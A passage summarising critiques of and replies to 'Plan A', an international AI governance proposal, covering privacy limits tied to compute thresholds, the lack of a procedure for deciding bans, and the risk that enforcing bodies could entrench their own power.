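The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that inspectors could read almost everything people ask AI to do. Plan A guarantees that providers keep no record of consumers' requests, but only for computing capacity equivalent to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It allows a million times as much capacity, up to the equivalent of 100 billion H100s, without that guarantee. One of the plan's developers replied that the plan would still work fairly well with far more private use, and even without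 its ban on advanced open-weight models. He also thinks surveillance would probably be worse if governments and companies raced ahead without a deal.

The critic's other main complaint is that Plan A has no set procedure for deciding what to ban. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job, and the American president and Xi Jinping settle the matter by bargaining and threatening each other. The critic doubts that either country would give a rival so much power over its economy on those terms. The plan's developer replies that openness about research would still be better than the present situation, and he invites suggestions for a better procedure.

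Another commenter thinks any group powerful enough to carry out such a plan could change it to keep more power for itself. Aguirre hopes to reduce this danger through publicly owned AI and government funds that hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. A research reserve would face a milder version of the problem, since Conner fears that secret approvals would lead to favouritism.
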